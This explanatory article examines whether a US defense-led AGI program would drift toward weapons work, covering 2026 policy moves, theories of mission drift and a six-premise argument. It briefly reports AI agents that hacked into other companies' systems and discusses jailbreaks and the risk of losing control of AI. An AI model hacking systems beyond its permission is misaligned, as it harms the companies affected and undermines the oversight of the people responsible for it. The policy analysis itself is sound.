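# Drift Toward Weapons Work in Defense-Led AGI Programs

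## What a defense-led AGI program would be, and what exists now

A defense-led AGI program is a government program to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) in which a defense ministry, an armed service or an intelligence agency sets the priorities and controls access to the results. AGI means an AI system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Some writers have proposed that the United States build AGI in a national program, usually to keep it militarily ahead of its rivals. Critics fear that a program under military or intelligence leadership would turn toward battlefield, cyber and strategic-weapons work, whatever its founders intended, and would train its models to obey commands.

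Part of that dispute depends on how developers build large AI models, which they do in two stages. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, computer code and other data, and the training software adjusts it slightly after each guess. This can take months on tens of thousands of specialized chips, and it gives the model its broad knowledge. In post-training, developers show the model examples of good answers, reward some kinds of behavior and discourage others. This stage adds skills too, but it also shapes whether the model follows instructions and which ones it refuses.

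Together, the two stages produce a very large file of numbers, the model weights. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model without asking its developer. They can also retrain it to remove a refusal, which costs far less than building a model from nothing. Most customers of the strongest American models don't hold the weights. They send requests over the internet to the developer or its cloud partner, and the developer can cut them off.

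### Degrees of state control

A government can be a customer, regulator, partner or owner of the organizations that build such models, and is often two or three of these at once.

A ministry that buys access as a customer takes the model more or less as the developer trained it, and the seller can decline the sale or attach conditions. In June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), addressed to the secretaries of State, War (the administration's name for Defense) and Energy and the heads of the intelligence agencies, among others. Giovanni Rocco of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation writes in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* that the memorandum orders faster purchasing of advanced models from several vendors and a revision of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons. Having several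 vendors weakens any one vendor's power to refuse. The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy sets out what the department expects of the models it buys.

A regulator sets conditions that every developer must meet, such as licenses, tests before release or a duty to report accidents. It can forbid things but does not choose the research. The US government does little of this for AI. Trump's Executive Order 14409, also of June 2026, does not authorize "any mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted in Eastern Mirror's *Donald Trump signs AI order to boost cyber defence*. Trump instead encouraged developers to give the government and some infrastructure operators 30 days of access before release. Earlier drafts had 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Military intelligence also has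 a role in the order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*. Trump assigned the section on deploying frontier models to the departments of the Treasury, Homeland Security, and War, with War acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications.

Partnership is looser and harder to observe from outside. The state offers money, electricity, secret data or protection from spies in return for early access and some say over priorities. The June memorandum partly follows this model. It calls for deeper partnerships with AI companies and instructs agencies to guard frontier models and data centers against foreign adversaries, according to GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). Resources can also flow to the state. Several developers have committed $2.4 billion of computing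 to the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's program for AI in science, according to Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026).

An owner holds the weights and sets the training goals. Partial forms of state ownership exist, and *Why we need a TVA for AI*, by business professor Kim Sung-jae, reviews several, including nonvoting shares, which would pay citizens part of the profits without giving the state any control, and golden shares, which would give the state a veto when public safety is at stake. Neither would let officials choose what a company trains. Outright seizure would, and Ackerman (2026) argues for it in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*.

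State ownership does not have to mean military direction, though. Ackerman, a journalist, wants to expropriate the companies partly because he sees them embedding themselves in the security state. Kim's model is the Tennessee Valley Authority, a civilian public electricity company that grew out of a dam and factories President Wilson began during the First World War, when the country needed explosives. Yet Kim's list of what advocates want the government to help manage includes AI models for code-breaking and national defense.

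### Who could lead, and what leadership controls

An American program has four plausible homes. The Department of War has the largest military research establishment and an office for fielding AI. The intelligence agencies, which the Director of National Intelligence coordinates, have technical staff and long experience keeping secrets. The NSA is both an intelligence agency and part of the Department of War. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* cites a Washington Post report that intelligence agencies sought a greater role in evaluating advanced models. The Energy Department runs national laboratories with some of the world's largest supercomputers, and it looks after both the nuclear arsenal and civilian science. Congress could also create a new agency and write its purpose into law.

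Whichever body leads would control the budget, hiring, secrecy, the model weights and the training goals. The budget would go largely to chips. A director who allots computing time decides which abilities researchers work on first, and can put cyberattack ahead of medicine without issuing an order about weapons. Control of hiring includes security clearances, which the United States generally grants only to citizens, so many people who now work in the field would be excluded. Classification determines who may read and check the results, and it allows a program to change its work without outsiders noticing.

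Custody of the weights and the choice of training goals should be considered together, because an agency with its own copy of the weights can redo the post-training for its own purposes, even if a civilian office wrote the original goals. A program housed in the Energy Department could therefore be defense-led in practice if the Department of War decided what the models should learn and who could use them.

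### The position in December 2026

The United States has announced no national AGI project. Private companies build the frontier models (the most capable at any given time), and officials speak as though this will continue. In November, Attorney General Todd Blanche said in a statement that American innovators would keep powering the technology (reprinted in Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026). *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance has praised the administration's preference for working with the companies over regulating them.

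On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence". The new term can mislead readers because researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system far better than people at nearly everything. But under Marine Corps guidance for carrying out the order, SI covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Trump also asked for a federal definition of SI within 60 days.

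The Pentagon has given its AI office a more ambitious name, but the office's work may have changed little. On 13 November the Department of War renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office. Cameron Stanley, who leads the Pentagon's AI work, described the mission as harnessing "sovereign Super Intelligence to ensure decisive military superiority across every domain". Taken alone, that is close to a mission statement for the program that critics fear. But the office's existing programs, tenders and partnerships continue as before, and The Vanguard USA reports a new logo and website rather than a plan to train a frontier model.

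On the day of the executive order, Trump also signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with six executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Alex Karp of Palantir, a large defense contractor, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. By that day, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had hacked into other companies' systems.

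Each company accepted what the accord terms four layers of controls and audits. The wording appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026):

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, particularly around cyber, biological and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking into systems;
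- an internal team with the power to check that those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board, which receives the reports and sees that the company fixes the problems.

The accord has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding" and the signers said it might make sense to turn the steps into law later. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that they also did not agree on a common auditor or a single testing method. The omission that matters for military drift is that none of the accord's four layers limits which military customers a developer may serve, or for what purposes. All four deal with whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

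### The Super Intelligence Force

The closest thing the American government has to a central AI body is the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on Truth Social on 4 October 2026. According to his post, reprinted by RedState (2026), its task is to coordinate the federal effort "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". It reports to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The press has since reported who its members are and how they divide the work.

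| Person | Office | Part in the force |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Director of National Intelligence | Chair; helps run the working group on the accord |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman, Federal Trade Commission | Vice chair |
| Emil Michael | Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering; the Pentagon's chief technology officer | Vice chair; builds the system through which companies report incidents |
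| Scott Kupor | Director, Office of Personnel Management | Vice chair |
| JD Vance, Pete Hegseth, Scott Bessent | Vice President; Secretary of War; Treasury Secretary | Members |
| Sean Cairncross | National Cyber Director | Helps run the working group on the accord |
| David Sacks, Condoleezza Rice | Former AI czar; former secretary of state | Outside participants |

Two of the force's four leaders thus come from intelligence and defense, and one of them is the chair, so the force is close to being defense-led. But its function is nothing like that of an AGI program. *Who is Jay Clayton?* (Financial Express, 2026) says that it will not operate as a research laboratory, and none of its reported tasks involves building a model. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) notes that it also has no statutory authority. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat,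 similarly complained that it lacked a durable strategy authorized by Congress.

Clayton's background is also more in finance than in weapons or computing. He was a corporate lawyer, then chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock-market regulator, from 2017 to 2020. He has cited that commission and the Federal Reserve as examples of how to manage risk, and he may let the industry set up its own standards body, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). This approach looks more like the start of a regulator than of a state laboratory.

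Most of what is public about the force's charter comes from press reports. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists the subjects the force must cover in its report to the president: AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible drawbacks of too much regulation. The charter also raises the question of whether the law should require AI companies to notify the government of security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

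*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the members adopted the charter at their first official meeting, on 15 October, which started a 120-day clock. They also commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications (technology with both civilian and military uses), and "model control and accountability". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) relays a White House account that the members discussed no new laws or rules. The leaders did warn companies against reporting incidents late or correcting them poorly. Two days later, Clayton said that the force was considering mandatory reporting, and cited Anthropic agents that had submitted incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests (MeriTalk, 2026, *AI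 Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*).

Michael's assignment deserves more attention than it has had. If the reporting system works as planned, companies will send the government early warnings of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its refusals) through a channel that a Pentagon official designed. The armed forces could learn a good deal from these reports about what private models can do, but the Pentagon would not get the weights or any say over training.

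Later moves have stayed within the same limits. On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force to coordinate AI prosecutions, protect the technology from misuse by foreign states and criminals, and act as the department's main contact with Clayton's task force, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). On 3 December members of Clayton's task force met the accord's signatories, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. Officials and companies also repeated the government's view that recent AI discoveries bearing on cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".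 The report that Clayton's task force owes the president is due on 12 February 2027, counting from the adoption of the charter.

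## What mission drift means, and the argument in six premises

Mission drift is a lasting shift in what an organization works on, away from its stated purpose, without an open decision to change that purpose. The Pentagon's renamed Super Intelligence Office has an openly military mission, so its military work isn't mission drift.

The word "lasting" excludes temporary emergency work. If scientists in a civilian program spend six months helping the armed forces after an attack and then return to their old work, the program has not drifted. "What an organization works on" means its budget, staff time and computing, whatever its leaders say. The condition about open decisions excludes a public vote by Congress to turn a civilian AI laboratory into a weapons laboratory. That vote might be a mistake, but citizens would know about it and could object. The encyclopedia entry *Mission Change in Nonprofit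 Organizations* defines mission drift more broadly, as any shift in a nonprofit's fundamental public purpose, including one that its board announces.

People often confuse mission drift, a change in an organization's work, with dual use, a property of a technology. During the Second World War, electricity from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) ran the uranium plants at Oak Ridge as well as farmhouses and aluminum smelters. Electricity had military and civilian uses whatever the TVA's managers intended. Whether the TVA drifted depends on how far its own work turned toward weapons.

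Spin-off is a separate case, in which a product spreads from the organization that made it to other users, as jet engines went from fighters to airliners and cheap hobby drones from parks to battlefields. The maker's purpose can stay the same. An AI company has not drifted just because an army uses its ordinary model in its offices, but it may be drifting if it begins training models to the army's specifications.

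### Where the idea comes from

Sociologists have long studied this process, usually under the name of goal displacement. Merton (1957), in *Social Theory and Social Structure*, argued that a large bureaucracy needs officials who follow rules reliably, so it cultivates a strong attachment to the rules, often stronger than the work requires. Officials then come to value the rules for their own sake, and in Merton's phrase, "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value". They also cope badly with cases that the rule-makers did not foresee.

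Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. The labor department refused him citizenship papers because the expedition, though it sailed under the American flag, had interrupted his five years of continuous residence in the United States. Merton added that officials in such a system seldom fully recognize the problem.

Merton's account explains how a means can replace an end, but it includes no pressure toward weapons. An AGI program might seek a lead over a foreign rival to protect some civilian good, and after some years judge itself only by the size of the lead. Applying the account to AGI programs goes well beyond Merton's essay, which was theoretical and relied on anecdotes.

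The sociologist Philip Selznick studied outside pressure on the Tennessee Valley Authority in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). *Dusty Books?* (Hinings, Greenwood and Meyer, 2018) summarizes his findings. The agency had promised to give local people a voice in its decisions. When powerful outside interests pressed their claims, the agency brought them into its leadership, which Selznick called co-optation, and their influence deflected it from its original goals. He observed that an agency that shares power tends to do so informally, because openly yielding to pressure looks improper. When it gives outsiders a formal role, it often shares only the symbols and paperwork of authority.

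Selznick's observation implies that a state AGI project's organization chart is weak evidence of who has influence over it. A general with no seat on the project's civilian advisory board might have much more influence than the board, even if the board has a public charter.

Drift can also happen without a powerful outsider or any bad intent. *Community Support and Goal Displacement in a Poor People's Cooperative Farm* (Finney and McGranahan, 1972) describes such a case in the American South. The staff of a federally funded health center founded the farm in 1968 to reduce malnutrition, and planned to give its poor members cheap or free vegetables and part-time wages. They knew the federal grants would last about three years and hoped to replace them with local labor, customers and volunteers, but too little of that help came. The farm grew from fewer than 100 acres to more than 500 and sold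 more and more of its crop to large commercial buyers.

Finney and McGranahan called the displacement partial and did not consider the farm a failure, since its members still received substantial benefits. They argued that the farm had no other way to survive. They also noticed that it had always had a commercial aim as well as a welfare aim, which made the change "seem quite natural". We can't predict how a national laboratory will behave from one vegetable farm, but the case clearly shows how an organization with two goals moves toward the one that brings in resources.

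### Signs that outsiders can check

A program can meet every technical target while its purpose changes. A paper whose abstract appeared on Legal History Blog (2017) credits Selznick with looking at social outcomes, where project managers usually look at technical outputs and efficiency. Four signs can help an observer detect a move toward military work.

The military share of the money is the easiest measure to understand. It should include computing time and staff as well as cash, and it matters more than the dollar amount. Suppose a program's military spending rises from $2 billion to $6 billion while its total budget rises from $10 billion to $30 billion. The military share is still 20 percent, and civilian spending has tripled to $24 billion. If the total budget had stayed at $10 billion, the same increase would have halved civilian spending to $4 billion. Money matters partly because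 researchers depend on whoever owns the equipment. Merton remarked that a physicist does not ordinarily own his cyclotron, and the same is true of most AI researchers and the data centers they use.

Technical requirements are a written list of what a system must do. A military sponsor might ask that a model run on an isolated network, pick out vehicles in aerial photographs, or carry out an operator's instructions without refusing. These requirements can change a design years before the change appears in the budget, so it matters who writes them and who can reject them.

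Access to results is harder to interpret. Growing secrecy can hide other changes, but a purely civilian program would also have to protect its model weights from theft. Drift is easier to judge from whether civilian scientists and independent evaluators still have access to the program, and whether it keeps secret only the findings a thief could use.

The rules on how a model may be used may come from a civilian statute, from the armed forces, or from the developer's usage policy, which limits by contract what customers may do with the model. Some contracts instead allow any lawful use, which lets the government use the model for anything the law permits, even if the developer's policy forbids it. Officials can switch from one set of rules to another by amending a contract, without changing the budget or the research.

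To use any of the four signs, an observer has to know what the program originally promised and what its figures were in its first year. A program that is secret from the first day may never disclose either.

### Manhattan, ARPANET and GPS

The Manhattan Project is the usual comparison for a national AGI project, and it did not drift. The US Army took charge in 1942 to build an atomic bomb, and controlled the money, requirements, secrecy and rules from early on. The reasons for the work did change. Many scientists had joined because they feared a German bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944 after learning that Germany had given up its effort, but most of his colleagues stayed, and the United States used the bombs against Japan. A project can therefore outlast the original reason for it without drifting in the strict sense, and critics of such a project have to object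 to its purpose.

Other military projects have produced civilian goods. The Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency paid for ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet. The network linked its first four sites in 1969 so that researchers could share scarce computers. Email soon made up most of the traffic, though it was not the planners' main aim. The Defense Department moved its operational sites to a separate network in 1983 and closed ARPANET in 1990. By then, the National Science Foundation was running a larger network for universities.

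The Global Positioning System (GPS) began in 1973 as a military program to guide forces and weapons. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, President Reagan promised civilians free use of the signal. In 2000, President Clinton ended the policy that deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. The Space Force still operates the satellites and the Pentagon still pays for most of the system, but anyone with a phone can use it.

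The TVA, which grew out of wartime explosives production, likewise became the largest electric utility in the United States, according to *Power Plays*, a history of the agency.

These cases show that military money does not always lead to military results, but they are weaker evidence against the fear of drift. Governments made the main changes openly, by law or by presidential announcement, and civilians benefited from GPS because the military shared it while continuing to operate it. An AGI program could likewise share some of its products and still put military work first. Its directors might also be less willing to share, because a navigation signal is much safer to give to everyone than the weights of an AGI model.

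### The six premises

Laid out in order, the critics' argument against a state AGI project runs as follows.

1. A government would justify such a project mainly by military advantage. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, expects an American project to aim at reaching AGI before the country's adversaries, strengthening national security and preventing authoritarian regimes from using AI to seize power. She takes no position on whether the project should exist.
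2. Engineers cannot technically separate general-purpose AGI from military use, because the skills that serve medicine or logistics also serve an army.
3. Military priorities tend to displace civilian ones in bodies that have military patrons or missions. This is a claim about a tendency, so GPS alone does not refute it.
4. Such a program would train its models to obey command. Obedience to authorized superiors would be its alignment target, the behavior that developers try to train into a model.
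5. Models trained that way would be more dangerous than models that can refuse some orders.
6. An available alternative would drift less.

The first three premises support a prediction that the program would turn toward weapons work. Premises 4 and 5 are about the models' character and could be true even if the program never built a weapon. Premise 6 gives advice based on the objection.

| If this premise fails | What remains of the argument |
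|---|---|
| 1. Military justification | It still covers programs that a defense body leads by design, but no longer state projects in general. |
| 2. No technical separation | Builders could make a system unfit for weapons work. That helps only if the limits survive retraining by whoever holds the weights. |
| 3. Displacement | The prediction of drift loses its main support. The worry about obedient models survives. |
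| 4. Training to obey | Drift remains a concern, but the special danger of obedient models disappears. |
| 5. Danger of obedience | Objections to the weapons work itself remain. |
| 6. A better alternative | Drift becomes a cost of every option, which favors safeguards inside a state program over rejecting it. |

The word "drift" fits poorly with Premise 1. If a president says outright that the country is building AGI for military advantage, then weapons work is the plan, as it was at Los Alamos. The word fits better if the program also promises cures and economic growth, while its funding depends on military advantage. Like the vegetable farm, the program would then have two goals from the beginning and could shift toward the better-funded one without announcing the change. A program with a defensive purpose, such as protecting computer networks, could also drift by moving into attack.

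Premise 2 supports the prediction of drift but makes premise 6 harder to defend. If any AGI would have military uses, then one built by a private company or a civilian agency would have them too. An alternative to a defense-led program would have to drift less because of who funds it and who can refuse weapons work.

The number of premises also limits how confident anyone should be in the argument. If a reader gives each of the first three an 80 percent chance of being true and treats them as independent, the chance that all three hold is about 51 percent. Adding premises 4 and 5 on the same assumptions lowers it to about 33 percent. The real figures could be higher, since a military justification makes military styles of training more likely, and a program could drift for reasons outside the argument.

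Premise 6 also depends on which alternative the critic has in mind. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an "Apollo project" for controllable and secure AI systems in place of a "Manhattan project" toward AGI. It also proposes an AI-for-science program under the Energy Department, the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health. Such a program might drift less, but it would give up the goal of AGI, so a supporter of the national project would not accept it as a substitute.

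*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research group Forethought, concludes very tentatively that a single project is probably worse than several. Its reason is the concentration of power, not weapons drift. The paper also observes that a single project's checks and balances would be a matter of policy, so leaders could reverse them more easily than they could remove competitors. That observation applies to drift as well.

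Even if all six premises are true, they compare the options only on drift and obedience. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) rates a US national project and lightly regulated private development on other dangers. It gives the national project a low risk of misuse and a high risk of war, and private development a high risk of misuse and a medium risk of war. It rates the risk of losing control of AI as high under both, and endorses neither. Someone who worries most about terrorists obtaining powerful models could therefore accept every premise and still prefer the national project.

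## Military superiority as the reason for a state AGI project

No government has yet had to justify a national AGI project, so the evidence for premise 1 comes from the writing of people who want or expect one. Their proposals rely heavily on military rivalry with China, but they differ on who should run the work, and some of their reasons have little to do with weapons.

### The commission's recommendation

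The proposal with the most official standing is the first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). Congress created the commission in 2000 to study what trade with China means for American security. All twelve members voted for the report, which recommends that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, but added that such systems would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to what researchers call superintelligence.

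The commission suggested that Congress authorize and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It also suggested that Congress direct the secretary of defense to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the higher of two ratings in a system that makes suppliers fill certain government orders before others. A chip factory with a DX order would have to fill it before its commercial orders and most other military orders.

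Companies would therefore build the AGI, and the Pentagon would give them priority for parts. The commission named no lead agency, so a president could have given the program to the Energy Department and still followed the text.

The only purpose stated in the recommendation is "U.S. AGI leadership", which could mean economic as well as military leadership. The rest of the report makes a military meaning likely. Its introduction begins with China's use of technology to modernize its armed forces quickly. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of Palantir, defended the idea by saying that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. Neither of the recommendation's two steps mentions protecting model weights, testing for safety or any civilian use.

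The commission's case for urgency is thin. According to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, the commission judged the United States and China "neck and neck", but that judgment covers many technologies, and the leader varies by technology. It doesn't show that the United States was about to lose its lead in AGI. The Decoder's headline also attributes the proposal to Congress, though it came from an advisory body.

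### Aschenbrenner's "Project"

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on AI safety at OpenAI until the company fired him in April 2024. Two months later he released *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay whose chapter "IV. The Project" is the best-known account of a state AGI program. Its main claim is a forecast that the government will take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028, whoever is president.

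Aschenbrenner thinks outright nationalization is possible but not necessary. He expects the leading laboratories to merge, more or less voluntarily, and to form a joint venture with the cloud companies and the government. The venture would deal with the Pentagon roughly as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does. Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He suggests that the Senate confirm the key officials, because the Manhattan Project's leaders kept it secret even from Congress.

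Although the project would include private companies, he calls it "integrally a defense project". He believes superintelligence could make the entire American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, so the armed forces would have to replace nearly all of it within a few years. The most urgent uses would be defensive, such as countering AI hackers, engineered diseases, and drone swarms that could destroy nuclear forces before anyone could launch them.

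Kannegieter (2024) argues that Aschenbrenner's claim that AGI is imminent depends on assumptions that need more scrutiny. Aschenbrenner also had money at stake, since he launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essay, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. He expected frightening demonstrations, perhaps of AI systems hacking on their own, to push Washington into action. AI agents did hack companies in 2026, but the administration responded with a voluntary accord and a task force, not a state project. His window for such a project runs until 2028.

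### A military lead without a state laboratory

Someone can want a military lead in AI without wanting the government to build AGI. In October 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that a coalition of democracies win a clear lead, even a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, building quickly and keeping chips from its adversaries. *The Hopium Wars*, by the physicist Max Tegmark, quotes his plan for the coalition to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority (the stick)". The coalition would also offer the benefits of AI to a growing number of countries in return for their support. According to *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China*, it would use the same technology to defeat censorship in autocracies.

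In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei expects AI to become the dominant source of military and economic power for any nation. He imagines a data center with the equivalent of 100 million geniuses and, as an illustration, assigns ten million each to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research, intelligence and general science. Forty million of the fifty million he assigns would be doing military or intelligence work.

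Yet he asks for a regulator modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test the strongest models, and the government could block the release of dangerous ones. The democracies in his coalition would remain sovereign while cooperating on drones, cyberdefense and classified computing. He doubts that it is safe to entrust such powerful AI entirely to governments or entirely to companies. The Decoder reports that in another essay that year, he wrote that democracies should use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

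Amodei's company would lose much of its independence in a state project, so he has an interest in preferring regulation. His argument still weakens the link between military advantage and a national program, because he cites nearly the same military reasons as Aschenbrenner but favors private development under public rules.

A more modest military aim is to avoid being caught off guard. The Hoover Institution (2024) asks what would happen if enemies used AI to spring a world-changing surprise on America and its friends. A government that feared this would need to know what the best models can do, but it could learn much of that by testing private models, without owning one.

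### Would the other reasons be enough?

| Proposal | Military advantage | Security of weights | Safety | Public benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission | "AGI leadership", in a report about rivalry with China | Absent from the recommendation | Absent from the recommendation | Absent from the recommendation |
| Situational Awareness | Main purpose | Enough by itself to require the project | A reason for a single chain of command | Private companies pursue it later |
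| Amodei | A lead for a coalition of democracies | Legal standards for companies | Compulsory tests, with power to block release | Shared within the coalition |

One can test how much the case for a state AGI project depends on military superiority by supposing that AGI had no military value and asking which of the other reasons would still call for such a project.

Security is the only reason for a state AGI project that Aschenbrenner treats as sufficient. He argues that no private company can hold off a foreign intelligence service whose top priority is to steal the model weights, and that only the government can provide the vetting, constant monitoring and physical protection of data centers. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) also starts from security, and claims that China's Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier laboratory.

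Even without military value, the weights would be worth stealing for commercial gain or to help terrorists make pathogens, though a foreign army would have less reason to try. The risk of theft is a reason for guards and counterintelligence, but it does not explain why whoever provides them should decide what the model learns. Forethought points out that the government could provide strong security to several companies, or require it of them. A single project would probably have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but it might attract more serious attacks, and sooner.

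Of the other arguments for a state AGI project, the safety argument depends least on military superiority. Competing companies have a motive to cut corners on safety, and Aschenbrenner thinks at least some would. A single project could stop for several months without losing customers to a competitor. Some designs for civilian or international projects rest on this argument, which would apply equally in a world without armies. Forethought accepts that one Western project would reduce racing between Western developers, but suggests that regulation could partly achieve this too. Competition also has some safety benefits, since companies scrutinize one another's systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

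Aschenbrenner also objects to a chief executive having sole command of superintelligence, which he thinks could be enough to overthrow the government. He has more trust in courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders, because these have lasted for centuries, while the special governance arrangements of AI laboratories failed their first test. This argument concerns power within a country, so it too would apply if no foreign army existed. It supports some form of public control, though a president with sole command of the only superintelligence would pose a similar danger.

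Public benefit is the weakest reason for a state AGI project in these proposals, because their writers mostly expect private companies to provide it. The Townhall columnist who wants AI used against cancer asks developers to spend at least 75 percent of their computing power on serving businesses, researchers and the public, and would direct the existing Genesis Mission toward a cure. Neither step requires the government to build a model. Kim's public electricity company is a better precedent for a project founded on public benefit, but few advocates of a crash program make that argument. The case for public money can also be financial. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht sketches a joint project for middle powers, which governments would fund because those countries' private capital markets are too small.

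Premise 1 is therefore well supported for the American crash programs that people have proposed, but less so as a claim about all possible state projects. A president who needed votes in Congress might also give different reasons from Aschenbrenner's. Townhall cites a September 2026 poll in which most respondents, including Trump voters, favored an immediate halt to superintelligence development. Faced with that opposition, a president might emphasize the Chinese threat more or promise cures for diseases.

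### Objections to superiority as a purpose

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, published a strategy for superintelligence in 2025. They agree with Aschenbrenner that superintelligence is a matter of national security, and they think that neither voluntary pauses nor attempts to keep governments out would change this. But they reject dominance as the goal, because a state that rushed to achieve it could lose control of its own AI and endanger everyone. They want the government to deter such attempts, keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and maintain the country's economic and military strength, all of which it could do without a crash program to build AGI.

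Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against unsafe AI, goes further in *The Hopium Wars*. He argues that Amodei's strategy works against American security interests, whatever one's ethics, because the machines would be the only winners of an AGI race. His institute made a similar objection when the commission published its recommendation a month later. If he is right, military advantage cannot justify the project, even to readers who care about nothing else. Supporters of the project have to show that its builders could control the AGI they built.

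*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a scenario in which the American government races to build advanced AI through a national project and then establishes control over AI development everywhere. Aschenbrenner similarly wants the United States to lead, and if necessary enforce, a regime that stops other countries from building superintelligence. In either case, the project's security work would continue long after it had built AGI.

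Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. The Manhattan Project produced a weapon, so anyone who takes it as a model starts with a military product in mind and has to argue for civilian uses afterward.

Forethought's paper asks whether Western countries should have one AGI project or several, which is a slightly different question from whether the government should run one. The paper is a rough research note, and its main finding is that nobody should be confident in an answer. A merger could speed up American work by pooling computing power, or slow it through bureaucracy. The paper tentatively favors several projects because a single one would concentrate power. There would be no rival developers with the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing, and people outside the project would get weaker AI services. The project would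 also work more closely with the White House, since the president would not have to divide attention among several developers.

Safeguards for a single project could include having many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, and legally barring the project from lobbying or investing in media companies. Forethought doubts that such limits would hold once the project had become very powerful. A defense ministry would add secrecy, which would make abuses harder to find.

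### How a founding reason becomes a measure of success

The reason officials give for a program affects how they later judge it. If a president asks Congress for money to stay ahead of China, Congress will want to know each year whether the country is still ahead. The program's director then needs figures to answer that question and gives computing time to the teams that can improve them. A cancer group may be doing excellent work, but that work doesn't help show that the country is ahead.

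The same pressure affects decisions about safety. Suppose intelligence agencies estimate an American lead of twelve months, and the safety staff find ambiguous test results and ask for a three-month delay. Aschenbrenner describes a similar dilemma. If the program measures its success in months of lead, the delay counts as losing a quarter of it, while the better chance of catching a fault isn't counted. The director could still choose the delay, and Aschenbrenner wants a lead partly so that the country can use some of it for safety. But the director would have to defend that choice to people who had voted for a race. Forethought likewise argues that if beating China was part of the reason for the merger, slowing down at a critical moment could be politically harder, even with a bigger lead.

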